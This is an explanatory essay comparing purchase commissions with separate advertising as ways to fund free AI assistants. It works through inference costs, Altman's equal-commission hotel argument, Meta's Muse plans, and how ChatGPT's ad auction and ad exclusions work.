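# Paying for free AI assistants: commissions on purchases compared with advertising

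## What a free assistant costs and who could pay

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions in ordinary language and, increasingly, carry out tasks for their users. Most users pay nothing. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and nearly 100 million of them pay, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). The rest use the free tier. In the third quarter of 2026, ChatGPT gained about 22 million paying users and 200 million free ones, according to 孙's *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (2026, in Chinese), which cites the technology outlet The Information. About 8.5 per cent of weekly users now pay.

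Someone has to cover the cost of the other nine in ten. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American users in early 2026. It has also tried to build a business in agentic commerce, in which an AI agent finds a product or booking and carries out some or all of the transaction. The assistant's operator could earn a commission, a fee that the seller pays when a purchase goes through. Advertising and commissions give the operator different reasons to care what the assistant recommends, so the choice between them affects how far users can trust the answers as well as whether the revenue covers the costs.

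### Why an answer costs more than a page view

A newspaper writes an article once, and each additional online reader costs it almost nothing, but a chatbot has to generate each reply from scratch. Its language model produces text in tokens, which average a little less than a word, and for each new token a bank of specialised chips runs a calculation over billions of numbers. Engineers call this work inference, as distinct from training, the far larger one-off job of building the model.

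TechRadar's *ChatGPT may be free to use* notes that an extra user usually costs a social network very little, while an extra chatbot user can set off dozens or hundreds of costly computations a day. Tom's Guide's *Ever wonder why ChatGPT is free?* notes that one more answer costs far less than creating the model did. But OpenAI would have to train its models even if it closed the free tier. Free users add the cost of inference, so any way of funding them has to cover at least that.

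List prices give a rough idea of what one answer costs. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model to $0.20 per million tokens of input and $1.20 per million tokens of output (TechSpot, *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). At those prices, a 500-token reply to 1,000 tokens of conversation would cost 0.08 cents. This indicates only the order of magnitude, because these are prices for outside developers and free users may well talk to a different model. Harvey (2026), in *ChatGPT's Free Ride Is Over*, gives a higher figure of about a third of a cent, without a source, and multiplies it by a trillion queries to get $3 billion a year "in electricity costs alone". That total is hard to believe for electricity, because it would be more than a third of what OpenAI reportedly spent on all inference in 2025, including chips and buildings. A third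 of a cent is believable as a rough figure for all the computing behind an answer.

An agent that browses and buys costs more to run than a chat assistant, because the model has to process every page the agent opens. Suppose it loads 20 shop pages of 5,000 tokens each and writes 5,000 tokens of its own. At the Luna prices, this would cost 2.6 cents, about thirty times as much as the chat reply. If the model also had to reprocess all the earlier pages at every step, the input would exceed a million tokens and the cost would reach about 22 cents. Operators avoid much of that repetition by storing intermediate results.

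There are few measurements of what shopping agents cost to run. The closest figure is for programming agents, whose active sessions use 10 to 20 times as many tokens as passive chat, according to a published benchmark cited by the investor Tunguz in *Ad Supported AI Works*. Programming agents work through long files for hours, so the ratio may not apply to a simple purchase such as a kettle.

### The bill for the free tier

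OpenAI does not publish what it spends on free users. The best public estimate is about $4 billion for 2025, or 40 to 50 per cent of its inference spending. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) calculated this in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, by subtracting the cost of serving paying users (about $4.5 billion) from the cost of all inference (a little over $8 billion). Both figures had been reported by The Information.

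Both inputs are leaks, and other leaked figures differ. The market research firm Sacra gives a compatible total of $8.4 billion for 2025. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* reports $8.67 billion for the first nine months, which would be about $11.6 billion for the year at the same pace. Audited accounts obtained by the journalist Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, don't settle the matter, because they show a "cost of revenue" of $7.5 billion with no separate line for free users.

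Part of the trouble may be where OpenAI books the expense. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that it counts free users' inference under sales and marketing, since the free tier is its main advertisement for the paid one. Zitron's accounts show sales and marketing expenses rising from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025, which is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't prove it. If all of the free tier's inference is counted there, it cost less than $5.73 billion in 2025, because the total also includes other marketing costs.

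Each free user costs only a few dollars a year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, of whom a reported 35 million subscribed, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Spread over the rest, $4 billion is a little more than $5 each for the year. The higher leaked total, with half of it assigned to free users, would give about $7.50. Sacra gives a projected inference bill of $14.1 billion for 2026. If the free share has stayed at 40 to 50 per cent, today's 1.1 billion free users cost between $5 and $6.50 each. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* describes a 2025 forecast in which OpenAI expected to earn $2 per free user in 2026 and $15 in 2030, through shopping commissions or possibly advertising. The $2 would not cover the computing, but the $15 would cover it with a good deal to spare if the cost per user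 stayed where it is.

In June 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI engineers had found a way to cut the cost of inference by more than half. After they applied it to people using ChatGPT without an account, a couple of hundred graphics processors were at one point enough to serve all of them. Those visitors use ChatGPT very little, however, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* calls it an open question whether the saving extends to the full product. Agents would raise costs, because a free tier that shopped for its users would use many more tokens per request than one that only chatted.

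The operator can also cut costs by giving free users less. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant the default for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, and stopped automatically passing their harder questions to stronger models. Any comparison of advertising with commissions has to account for this, because without revenue from either, free users might get fewer answers or a weaker model's answers, rather than the same answers without a sponsor.

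### The possible payers

The most familiar payer is the user, who pays a monthly subscription. In the United States, ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month and the more limited ChatGPT Go costs $8. Prices are lower in some countries; in India, Go costs ₹399, about $4.40. The fee doesn't depend on how many questions the subscriber asks or whether any of them leads to a purchase.

An advertiser pays either for each impression, meaning one showing of an ad, or for each click, whether or not anyone buys. Harvey cites reports that OpenAI initially charged $60 per thousand impressions, which Harvey calls unusually high. That is 6 cents per impression, enough to pay for about 18 answers even at Harvey's own figure for the cost per answer.

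A seller pays commission only when a sale goes through, so the operator bears the cost of every search that doesn't lead to one. How much this matters depends on the conversion rate, the share of shopping sessions that end in a purchase. It also depends on the take rate, which is the commission as a percentage of the purchase price. At a take rate of 3 per cent, the sale of a $120 suitcase yields $3.60. If each session costs 2.6 cents, the operator recovers its computing costs when about one session in 140 ends in such a sale. If each session costs 22 cents, it needs about one in 16.

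These arrangements can overlap. ChatGPT Go carries ads, so the subscriber and the advertiser both pay. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that OpenAI expected tens of millions of existing subscribers to move to the cheaper plan, and hoped to earn more by showing ads to more people than it had from the $20 subscription.

Investors currently provide much of the money, and no user action triggers it. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, and early in 2026 it closed a $122 billion funding round (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). By November 2026 it was seeking more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock market listing until 2027 (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). Most of the spending goes on research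 and training, so free answers don't account for the whole loss. But investors put up money because they expect the company to earn it back, and its more than one billion free users are part of what they are investing in.

A firm can also pay for its assistant with revenue from another business, as Google can with search advertising. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* emphasizes that OpenAI, unlike Google, has no such business outside AI. However, OpenAI's subscribers and corporate customers already help pay for its free tier.

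An operator has reason to encourage whatever triggers payment. A subscription business gains when people renew. An advertising business gains from more and longer conversations, at least if it charges by the impression. A commission business gains when conversations end in a purchase, especially an expensive one or one with a high commission rate. Whether these different incentives affect the assistant's answers is an empirical question.

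### One purchase from request to refund

Someone might ask a personal agent, an AI system that acts for one user across websites and accounts, to find a cabin suitcase for under $150. OpenAI's personal agent is called "dots". The details of the approval and payment steps below come from ChatGPT Wallet, the means of payment OpenAI gave dots in November 2026.

1. The user makes the request. If the operator sells advertising, it can already earn something here by showing an ad near the reply.
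2. The agent searches product catalogues or opens shops' pages. A seller could pay to appear in the catalogue at all.
3. The agent compares what it has found and puts a few suitcases in order. A seller could pay for a higher place, which would break answer independence, the rule that payment must not change what the assistant says or how it ranks options.
4. The user approves. With ChatGPT Wallet this means checking the items, the total and the chosen card, then passing a security check such as a fingerprint scan. No fee arises from the approval itself.
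5. The agent pays. The card network swaps the real card number for a token that works for this one purchase, so that neither the shop nor the agent receives the card details. A sale now exists, and with it the basis for a commission.
6. The shop delivers. It also keeps control of pricing and customer service. Commission schemes often hold back the fee until the period for returns has run out.
7. If the suitcase doesn't fit the overhead locker, the shop takes it back and refunds the buyer. The operator then normally forfeits its commission, though it has already paid for the computing.

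OpenAI eventually wants to loosen the fourth step. Inquisitr reports that the company expects users to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time, and leave the rest to the agent. The ranking in the third step would then determine which product the agent buys, without the user reviewing the alternatives.

### Links, in-chat checkout and agents on shops' own sites

The same suitcase can reach the buyer by three technical routes, and they differ in whether anyone owes the operator a commission.

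The oldest is the affiliate link, a web link containing a code that identifies who sent the shopper. If the shopper clicks the link and buys something on the shop's site within a set time, the shop credits the sender with a commission. Websites that review products have long earned money this way. eWeek, which carried Harvey's article, tells readers that it may make money when they click on links to its partners, and that payments from companies may affect where products appear on its site. The company behind an assistant can put such links in the assistant's answers without building a payment system, but it depends on the shop's records to know what it has earned.

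With in-chat checkout, the buyer pays inside the assistant and never visits the shop's site. The shop has to connect its catalogue and ordering system beforehand, so it has a contract with the assistant's provider, and the contract can include a take rate. OpenAI introduced one such service, Instant Checkout, in September 2025 with merchants including Etsy and Walmart, but soon moved away from it to focus on helping people find and compare products.

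An agent can also use the shop's own website, filling in the order form as a person would. This works with the widest range of shops because it needs no prior agreement, but it also gives the weakest claim to a fee, because a shop that has signed no agreement owes no commission unless the agent came through an affiliate link. Inquisitr notes that retailers' fraud systems can mistake a valid agent purchase for suspicious activity and cancel it, and some companies deliberately block agents. ChatGPT Wallet lets dots buy directly from businesses, and OpenAI has said that it will not take a share of the sales at first. It also limited the launch to American subscribers on its paid Pro plan.

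## The case for commissions on purchases

OpenAI is taking no share of what dots buy for now, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea in March 2025 in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About Building a Consumer Tech*. Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes the newsletter, had pressed him to sell advertising, arguing that ads would let OpenAI earn from people who would never subscribe, and earn more as they used ChatGPT more. Altman said he would be much more excited to try charging an affiliate fee. He said many people were deciding what to buy with Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web at length and writes a report. OpenAI could charge something like 2 per cent when they bought a product it had found, and would never take money to change a product's placement. He didn't rule out ads, but said he didn't like them much.

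The 2 per cent was an example given in conversation and not a price. On the $120 suitcase it would come to $2.40.

### Altman's hotel argument

Altman gave a fuller version in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025). His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, had used GPT-5 on a trip through France and Spain that summer to find almost every meal and every hotel but the first. Cowen had booked the hotels elsewhere, so OpenAI earned nothing, which seemed wrong to him.

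Altman argued that businesses buy ads above Google's search results because the results don't already put them first, and that nobody would need the ads if Google always gave the best answer. He said people trust ChatGPT, despite its mistakes, because it is trying to give them the best answer. Taking payment to put a worse hotel above a better one would probably be "catastrophic" for its relationship with users, he said. He thought it was "probably okay" if ChatGPT showed the hotel it rated best and took the same commission on a booking as it would from any other hotel.

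The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People ask ChatGPT for a hotel because they believe it is trying to find them the best one.
2. If a hotel could pay for a higher place, that belief would be false, and people would stop trusting the answers.
3. If every hotel pays the same cut, OpenAI earns the same whichever one the user books.
4. OpenAI then has no financial reason to put a worse hotel above a better one.
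5. So it can earn money from bookings without losing its users' trust.

The argument depends on the third step, which requires the fee to be the same for every choice. If one hotel paid 15 per cent and another paid 5 per cent, OpenAI would have a reason to favour the first, much as if that hotel had bought its place in the ranking.

The second step is weaker than Altman suggests. A few days earlier, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay and the AI*, he had told Thompson that trust in ChatGPT would fall "precipitously" if OpenAI ever gave less than its best effort, which gave the company a strong incentive not to. That incentive depends on users noticing. Someone who books a decent hotel never sees the better one that the assistant left out, so a small bias could last for years without reducing trust in the operator. A company worried about its reputation is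 therefore more likely to avoid blatant paid ranking than a small bias.

Altman's explanation of why people trust ChatGPT also fits subscribers better than free users. He told Cowen that users were paying for it, "or hopefully" all were, but about nine in ten weekly users aren't. Their reassurance has to come from the equal commission instead of a subscription.

### What an equal cut leaves unequal

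"The same cut" could mean the same percentage or the same amount of money. At 2 per cent, OpenAI would earn $9 from a three-night stay at $150 a night and $15 from one at $250 a night, so it would still earn more from the more expensive hotel. A flat fee of $10 per booking would remove that difference. But $10 is most of the price of a $12 phone cable, so a general shopping assistant would need different fees for different kinds of goods, and would then earn more by suggesting a weekend away than by suggesting a book.

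Some sellers also pay no commission, and OpenAI's treatment of them departed a little from the ideal. Less than three weeks before Altman spoke to Cowen, the company had launched Instant Checkout, which charged the merchant a small fee on each purchase. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, reports OpenAI's assurance that it ranked products purely on relevance and that the fee had no effect on the results. When several shops stocked the same product, however, ChatGPT chose which shops to show partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, which gave shops that had agreed to pay the fee an advantage. It also considered price, availability, quality and whether the shop was the primary seller.

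One innocent reason for this is that buying inside the chat saves the user a few steps. Thompson also saw a business model in it. He suggested to Altman that if ten retailers sold the same product, OpenAI could give priority to those that used Instant Checkout and earn its money from those sales. Altman didn't address the suggestion, but he agreed a little later when Thompson said that affiliate fees seemed a clear win.

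Charging every seller the same commission also leaves the assistant's provider with a financial incentive to encourage buying. Every hotel may pay the provider the same commission, but the provider earns nothing when a user stays in a friend's spare room or repairs an old suitcase instead of replacing it.

Altman also said that nothing should influence the assistant's guess at the best hotel. If OpenAI enforced this rule, called answer independence, perfectly, the size of the fees wouldn't matter. But the same rule would protect answers from advertisers' money, so it gives no reason to prefer commissions. Commissions can make breaking the rule less tempting than advertising does, but only to the extent that the fees are equal.

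### Zuckerberg's plan for Muse

Mark Zuckerberg also plans to charge commissions, although his company, Meta, already makes nearly all its money from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps. He set out his plan for Muse, Meta's personal agent, on a call with investors on 21 October 2026. Businesses will pay a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Consumers will use Muse for free unless they want more usage or more advanced models. *Meta's Muse AI* (Sunny K S) reports that businesses could also subscribe for extra features.

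Meta usually builds a large audience before it tries to make money from it. On Meta's earnings call, an analyst asked whether it could do this with Muse, an agent that costs so much more to run. Zuckerberg replied that Meta would work on making money "somewhat sooner" than usual because of the computing bill and the amount of shopping people were already doing through Muse. He also planned to make Muse use computing ten times as efficiently within a year and hoped for large profits within several years, according to 东方财富网's Chinese-language report *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

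Zuckerberg said Meta's apps earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" for each American user, and he expects Muse to earn more than that over time. At Altman's commission of 2 per cent, earning $300 a year from each user would require $15,000 of purchases per person, or $3,000 at 10 per cent. Meta would therefore need a much higher commission than Altman's, extremely heavy use, or substantial subscription revenue as well.

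The plan Osmonbekov describes doesn't include an equal cut either. Three months earlier, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg had said he expected more of the company's agent products to become like its advertising, where "businesses only pay us when we achieve results for them". He added that this would, over time, let Meta run an auction over its computing capacity. He was talking about agents in general, before Muse was on the market, and didn't say that sellers would bid for a place in Muse's recommendations. If they did, the third step of Altman's argument would fail, because the seller that offered the most per sale would also be worth the most to Meta. Altman and Zuckerberg both want sellers to pay when a purchase goes through, but only Altman has made an equal fee a condition.

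### What users and sellers get from it

Under either version, the operator earns nothing until the user buys something, and people presumably mostly buy what they want, whereas an ad can earn money even if it wastes the user's time. The operator also normally loses its commission when a user returns a purchase, so it has a reason to avoid recommending things that people will send back.

A purchase is imperfect evidence that the buyer is better off, though. People keep things they regret buying, and many never learn that they overpaid. Returns are also a much better check on goods, such as suitcases, than on travel, because travelers can't return a disappointing hotel stay.

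Commissions appeal to sellers, who pay only when something sells. If one impression in 500 leads to the sale of the suitcase, the shop spends $30 on ads to make that sale at OpenAI's reported initial price of 6 cents per impression, compared with $2.40 for a 2 per cent commission. Ads are cheaper only if more than one impression in 40 leads to a sale. A commission also suits a small shop with no marketing budget, since the shop can pay it out of the money from the order. But in this example the operator earns $27.60 less from the commission than from the ads, so an operator that could sell ads at that price would have little reason to switch.

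The advantage is also narrower than it looks, because ads can be tied to results too, as Zuckerberg's description of Meta's advertising shows. A seller also gains only from incremental sales, those it would not have made without the assistant. Sunny K S notes that merchants will need to separate these from the rest. If half of the shop's sales through an assistant would have happened anyway, a 2 per cent commission on all of them costs as much as a 4 per cent commission on the incremental ones.

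Free assistants also serve people who can't afford a subscription. On the July call, Zuckerberg said Meta had long tried to make its products "affordable and accessible for everyone" and was taking the same approach to AI. Altman told Cowen something similar. He was certain that ChatGPT and hotel booking were not the best way for OpenAI to make money, but he wanted to put a very capable AI in everybody's hands and was happy for the company to do some things that didn't maximise its income.

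Under commissions, a student who uses the assistant only for homework pays nothing. The sellers pay, and will probably recover some of the cost through higher prices, so shoppers subsidize people who don't shop. This free access is a good argument against relying on subscriptions alone, but it doesn't help in choosing between commissions and advertising, because an assistant with ads can also be free.

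### Conversations that end without a purchase

The most serious objection to commissions as a way of funding a free tier is that most conversations with an assistant involve no purchase. When someone wants help with an essay or an explanation of a blood test, the operator still has to pay for the computing. Advertisers might pay to appear beside at least some of these conversations, but no seller owes a commission on any of them.

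A few purchases can pay for many conversations. Zuckerberg put the average Muse purchase at over $200. A two per cent commission on $200 is $4, enough for about 1,200 answers at Harvey's figure of a third of a cent each. If a free ChatGPT user costs between $5 and $6.50 a year, OpenAI would need $250 to $325 of purchases per user each year to cover that with the same commission, or about one and a half purchases at the Muse average.

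That figure is an average over everyone on the free tier. If only one free user in ten bought anything through ChatGPT, each of those buyers would have to spend $2,500 to $3,250 a year there. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout only in the United States, so at the start American shoppers would have been paying for free users everywhere.

Relying on a few purchases also makes each one matter more to the operator, which gives it a reason to look for a sale in conversations that aren't about shopping. For example, the assistant might answer a question about back pain by recommending a mattress. Charging every mattress maker the same fee wouldn't remove this incentive.

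Cowen told Altman that competition might keep commissions low, though paid ranking didn't worry him. A traveller could use the smartest model to find the best hotel and then book it through a cheaper, "stupider" agent, so OpenAI could charge no more than that agent did. OpenAI had found the hotel for Cowen's own trip and earned nothing from it.

Altman accepted that margins would fall dramatically on hotel bookings and most other goods and services. He was happy about this and thought companies like OpenAI would make more money at lower margins. Cowen then asked how commissions could pay for making the model smarter. Altman conceded that the way to make money from the world's smartest model was "certainly not hotel booking", and said he would rather use it to discover new science.

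The concession weakens the case less than it might seem to, because commissions need only cover the free tier's inference. But Cowen's point applies to inference too. Most of the computing goes into searching and comparing, and an agent that only fills in the booking form avoids nearly all of it. To recover the cost of the search, OpenAI would have to persuade the traveller to book in ChatGPT, or get the hotel to pay for a customer who booked elsewhere.

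## The case for advertising kept apart from answers

If a hotel had paid to appear beneath ChatGPT's answer to Cowen, OpenAI could have earned money whichever site Cowen used to book. OpenAI began testing such ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below the answer in a box labeled "sponsored", for logged-in adults on the free tier and ChatGPT Go. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you."

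Keeping ads separate from answers is attractive because it lets a seller pay to appear near the advice without gaining any control over it. Unlike a commission, the money for a separate ad doesn't come from the product the assistant recommends, and the model can write the answer without information about who is paying or whether anyone is.

### How an ad reaches a conversation

When someone asks ChatGPT for a cabin suitcase, one system writes the answer and another looks for an ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ad system works. It finds possible matches among the available ads by turning the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar subjects). A language model trained for the task then interprets the chat and selects candidates. The system also checks relevance,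 the advertiser's budget and OpenAI's rules, and an auction picks the winner and sets the price. The system can still drop an ad just before it is shown if the ad looks inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

Advertisers must write a "context hint" describing the conversations where their ad would be relevant, instead of buying a keyword as they can on a search engine. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) puts the hint's length at up to 280 characters. A suitcase maker might write "people planning short flights who want to avoid baggage fees". The hint guides the matching but guarantees nothing, according to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. The system also considers the ad's text and the page it links to. If the user has personalisation switched on, it can draw on past chats and what ChatGPT remembers about them.

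OpenAI describes its auction as relevance-weighted and second-price. In the usual version, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by a measure of its relevance. The ad with the highest score wins, and the advertiser pays only the minimum bid it needed to win. Suppose one suitcase maker bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Their scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the lower bid wins. The winner pays $2.50 per click, the bid at which the two scores would have been equal.

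### What advertisers pay for and what they learn

OpenAI at first charged advertisers only for impressions. In May 2026 it added payment per click and opened a self-service site for advertisers, as OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) explains. It now recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also ask the system to target people likely to buy or sign up, though many who do this still pay per click.

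By the end of August, most ad campaigns were priced per click or used bidding aimed at outcomes such as sales, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). This weakens OpenAI's incentive to prolong conversations, because when advertisers pay per click, a longer conversation earns it more only if someone clicks an ad.

Advertisers get totals for how many people saw an ad, clicked it and went on to buy, and for what the ad cost. The purchase count depends on data the advertiser sends to OpenAI, either through a piece of code on its website (a "pixel") or through a direct connection. OpenAI says in its user help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, that advertisers never receive chats, memories, names, email addresses or IP addresses. If a user chooses to message an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only those messages.

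A click on an ad can still reveal something about the user's conversation, because advertisers can put a tracking code in each ad's link. A shop that writes one ad for new parents and another for retirees can use the code to guess what kind of conversation a visitor came from. The guess may be wrong, because OpenAI doesn't treat advertisers' targeting hints as exact instructions.

### Users and topics without ads

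Subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business and education plans see no ads. OpenAI also shows no ads in temporary chats or to anyone who says they are under 18 or whose behaviour suggests it. Free users can turn off ads, but they get fewer messages a day and lose tools such as image generation.

OpenAI also keeps ads away from certain conversations. The list in its *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, includes conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, and conversations about political campaigning, gambling or weapons. A passing mention of one of these subjects doesn't necessarily rule out an ad.

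OpenAI has separate rules about what advertisers may sell. It bans ads for dating apps, alcohol, gambling and political causes. It allows some financial, medical and legal advertisers on a limited basis, mostly in the United States. A lender can therefore advertise personal loans in ChatGPT, but not beside a conversation in which someone says they can't pay the rent.

Because of these exclusions, advertising, like commissions, earns nothing from many conversations, and revenue from other conversations has to cover their cost. Someone worried about a blood test should be able to ask about it without earning OpenAI any money under either system. Search Engine Land reports that ads appeared after roughly one in five questions on the free tier. Advertising can still earn money from more kinds of conversations than commissions can, such as those about learning Spanish or renovating a kitchen,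 even when the assistant has no product to offer.

### What has changed since the launch

OpenAI has changed much of the programme in less than a year.

| | At launch, February 2026 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States | 89 |
| Advertisers | A small group working directly with OpenAI | Tens of thousands, including small firms using the self-service site |
| Payment | Per impression | Per impression or per click, with bidding aimed at sales |
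| Choice of ad | The most relevant ad first | Relevance and the advertiser's bid both count |
| Position | Below the answer | Also, in tests, on screen while ChatGPT generates an image |
| Health | No ads near health topics | No ads near personal health conversations |

OpenAI has changed how it chooses ads, which is a central part of the programme. At launch, OpenAI told users that they would see the most relevant ad first. Now an advertiser can make up for a less relevant ad with a higher bid. This is normal for online advertising and doesn't breach the promise about answers, but the ads users see now depend partly on how much advertisers bid.

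Some newer ad formats also resemble conversations. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (2026) introduces Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September. Someone who clicks on an ad can start a chat with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. A user who has just received neutral advice about suitcases could then get a suitcase maker's sales pitch in much the same form. The label on the original ad would have to be clear enough for the user to remember that the adviser had changed.

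### From last resort to principles

For nearly two years, OpenAI's leaders dismissed ads as a "last resort", according to *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads* (2026), a guide by the marketing agency Workshop Digital. Altman had also warned that ads could erode trust. By March 2025 he was telling Thompson that he preferred affiliate fees but wouldn't rule ads out. In December 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" and postponed its advertising plans and its work on shopping agents to focus on improving ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026). It announced the ads about six weeks later, on 16 January 2026.

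In June its executives told the trade publication AdExchanger at the Cannes advertising festival that the company was "clearly in the advertising business now". At the end of August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

Altman didn't break his word, since calling advertising a last resort left open the possibility of using it. But the episode shows that a company can abandon a stated preference when it needs money. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI had more than $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments and annualised revenue of about $20 billion, according to Search Engine Land.

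Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, set out five principles in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026):

- Advertising has to support OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Ads don't influence answers, and OpenAI always labels them and keeps them separate.
- OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
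- Users can turn off personalisation, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan.
- OpenAI doesn't optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT, and puts their trust and experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI's free tier supports the argument from access, because free users who accept ads get more messages and tools than those who refuse them. People who can't pay can still use ChatGPT without ads, so advertising funds the extra messages and tools rather than basic access. The argument is weaker for ChatGPT Go, whose subscribers pay and still see ads.

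Poorer users may also see more ads. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial groups, and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. The odds of an account receiving an ad fell by about 2 per cent for every extra $1,000 of household income it represented, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Compounded over a $50,000 difference in income, that would cut the odds by almost two thirds. The researchers couldn't tell why, and the conversations may have differed between accounts. They also found only about one ad for every 35 conversations, far fewer than one in five questions, so how often ads appear evidently depends a great deal on what people ask and when.

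### Why ads can earn where commissions can't

Besides earning money from people who would never subscribe, which was Thompson's point to Altman, advertising gets around several of the difficulties with commissions.

Advertisers pay for attention, so OpenAI doesn't have to track whether the user buys anything. In the examples Search Engine Land describes, travel questions triggered ads most often, and a request for help planning a trip to Palm Springs brought up a Booking.com ad that searched for hotels there. If the user clicks on such an ad and books by telephone a week later, OpenAI still earns its fee for the click. A commission would depend on someone tracing the booking back to ChatGPT.

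With ads, OpenAI also doesn't need a shop's permission to complete a purchase. It needs only a willing advertiser and a page for the user to open. Hale (2026) reports in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* that Amazon signed a deal in September 2026 that opened ChatGPT ads to its own advertisers. Days later Amazon blocked Muse, so a shop can evidently want an assistant's users to visit while refusing to let an agent shop for them.

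With an ad auction, the operator doesn't have to decide what to charge. An operator that takes a commission has to choose a percentage for phone cables, suitcases and hotel rooms without knowing the seller's profit on any of them. In an auction, sellers use their own profit figures to decide what to bid. A shop that makes $40 on a suitcase and sells one to every tenth visitor from an ad can afford up to $4 per click. Under second-price rules, it has little reason to bid less, because a lower bid reduces its chance of winning without reducing the price it pays if it wins, which depends on its rivals' bids.

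If rivals drove the price up to $4, OpenAI would collect $40 for every suitcase sold, compared with $2.40 from a 2 per cent commission. That would help fund free answers, but the shop might raise its prices to recover some of the money. An auction also needs competing bidders to produce a good price, and not every ad space attracts them. In November OpenAI signed deals with two advertising technology companies to fill unused space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* (2026).

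Ads can also help users by showing them something the answer left out. When a question named DoorDash or Netflix, the ad was sometimes for a direct competitor. Simo argues that ads can bring small businesses to people who might never have found them. This is plausible for a new company the model knows little about. But a small shop with thin margins may be unable to afford $3 for a visitor who will probably leave without buying, and would do better paying a commission on purchases.

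Evidence that the ads work for sellers is mixed. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) relays favourable results from measurement companies working with OpenAI. WeightWatchers paid 15.3 per cent less for each customer attributed to ChatGPT ads than its average for paid search, and 93 per cent of the visitors the ads brought to the bag maker Portland Leather were new. Neither figure shows how many sales the ads caused, since a new visitor might have found the shop anyway. One measurement company did report a statistically significant rise in sales for the wellness brand Dose. But these are selected successes. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they were seeing no results from the ads.

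### What other companies allow

Google runs ads in some of its AI products but not others. Ads from existing search and shopping campaigns can appear above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) documents. In January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). Google can afford to wait because its advertising business already brings in $265 billion a year.

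Microsoft also shows ads in its assistant, Copilot, separately from the unpaid response, and draws them from its advertisers' existing campaigns. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, tried ads and then dropped them. Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of all ads, including sponsored links beside a conversation and paid mentions within it.

Meta's position is less settled, because the fees Zuckerberg plans to charge sellers for Muse could become much like ads if sellers had to bid against each other.

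### Whether the separation will last

Many people who accept that ads are separate from the answers today doubt that this will last. The journalist John Battelle, in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), called the first ads "harmless enough" and compared them with the early ads on Google and Facebook, but he expected them to grow into something that would "make Instagram look tame". He saw a large loophole in OpenAI's pledges, because the company also said it would develop new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users.

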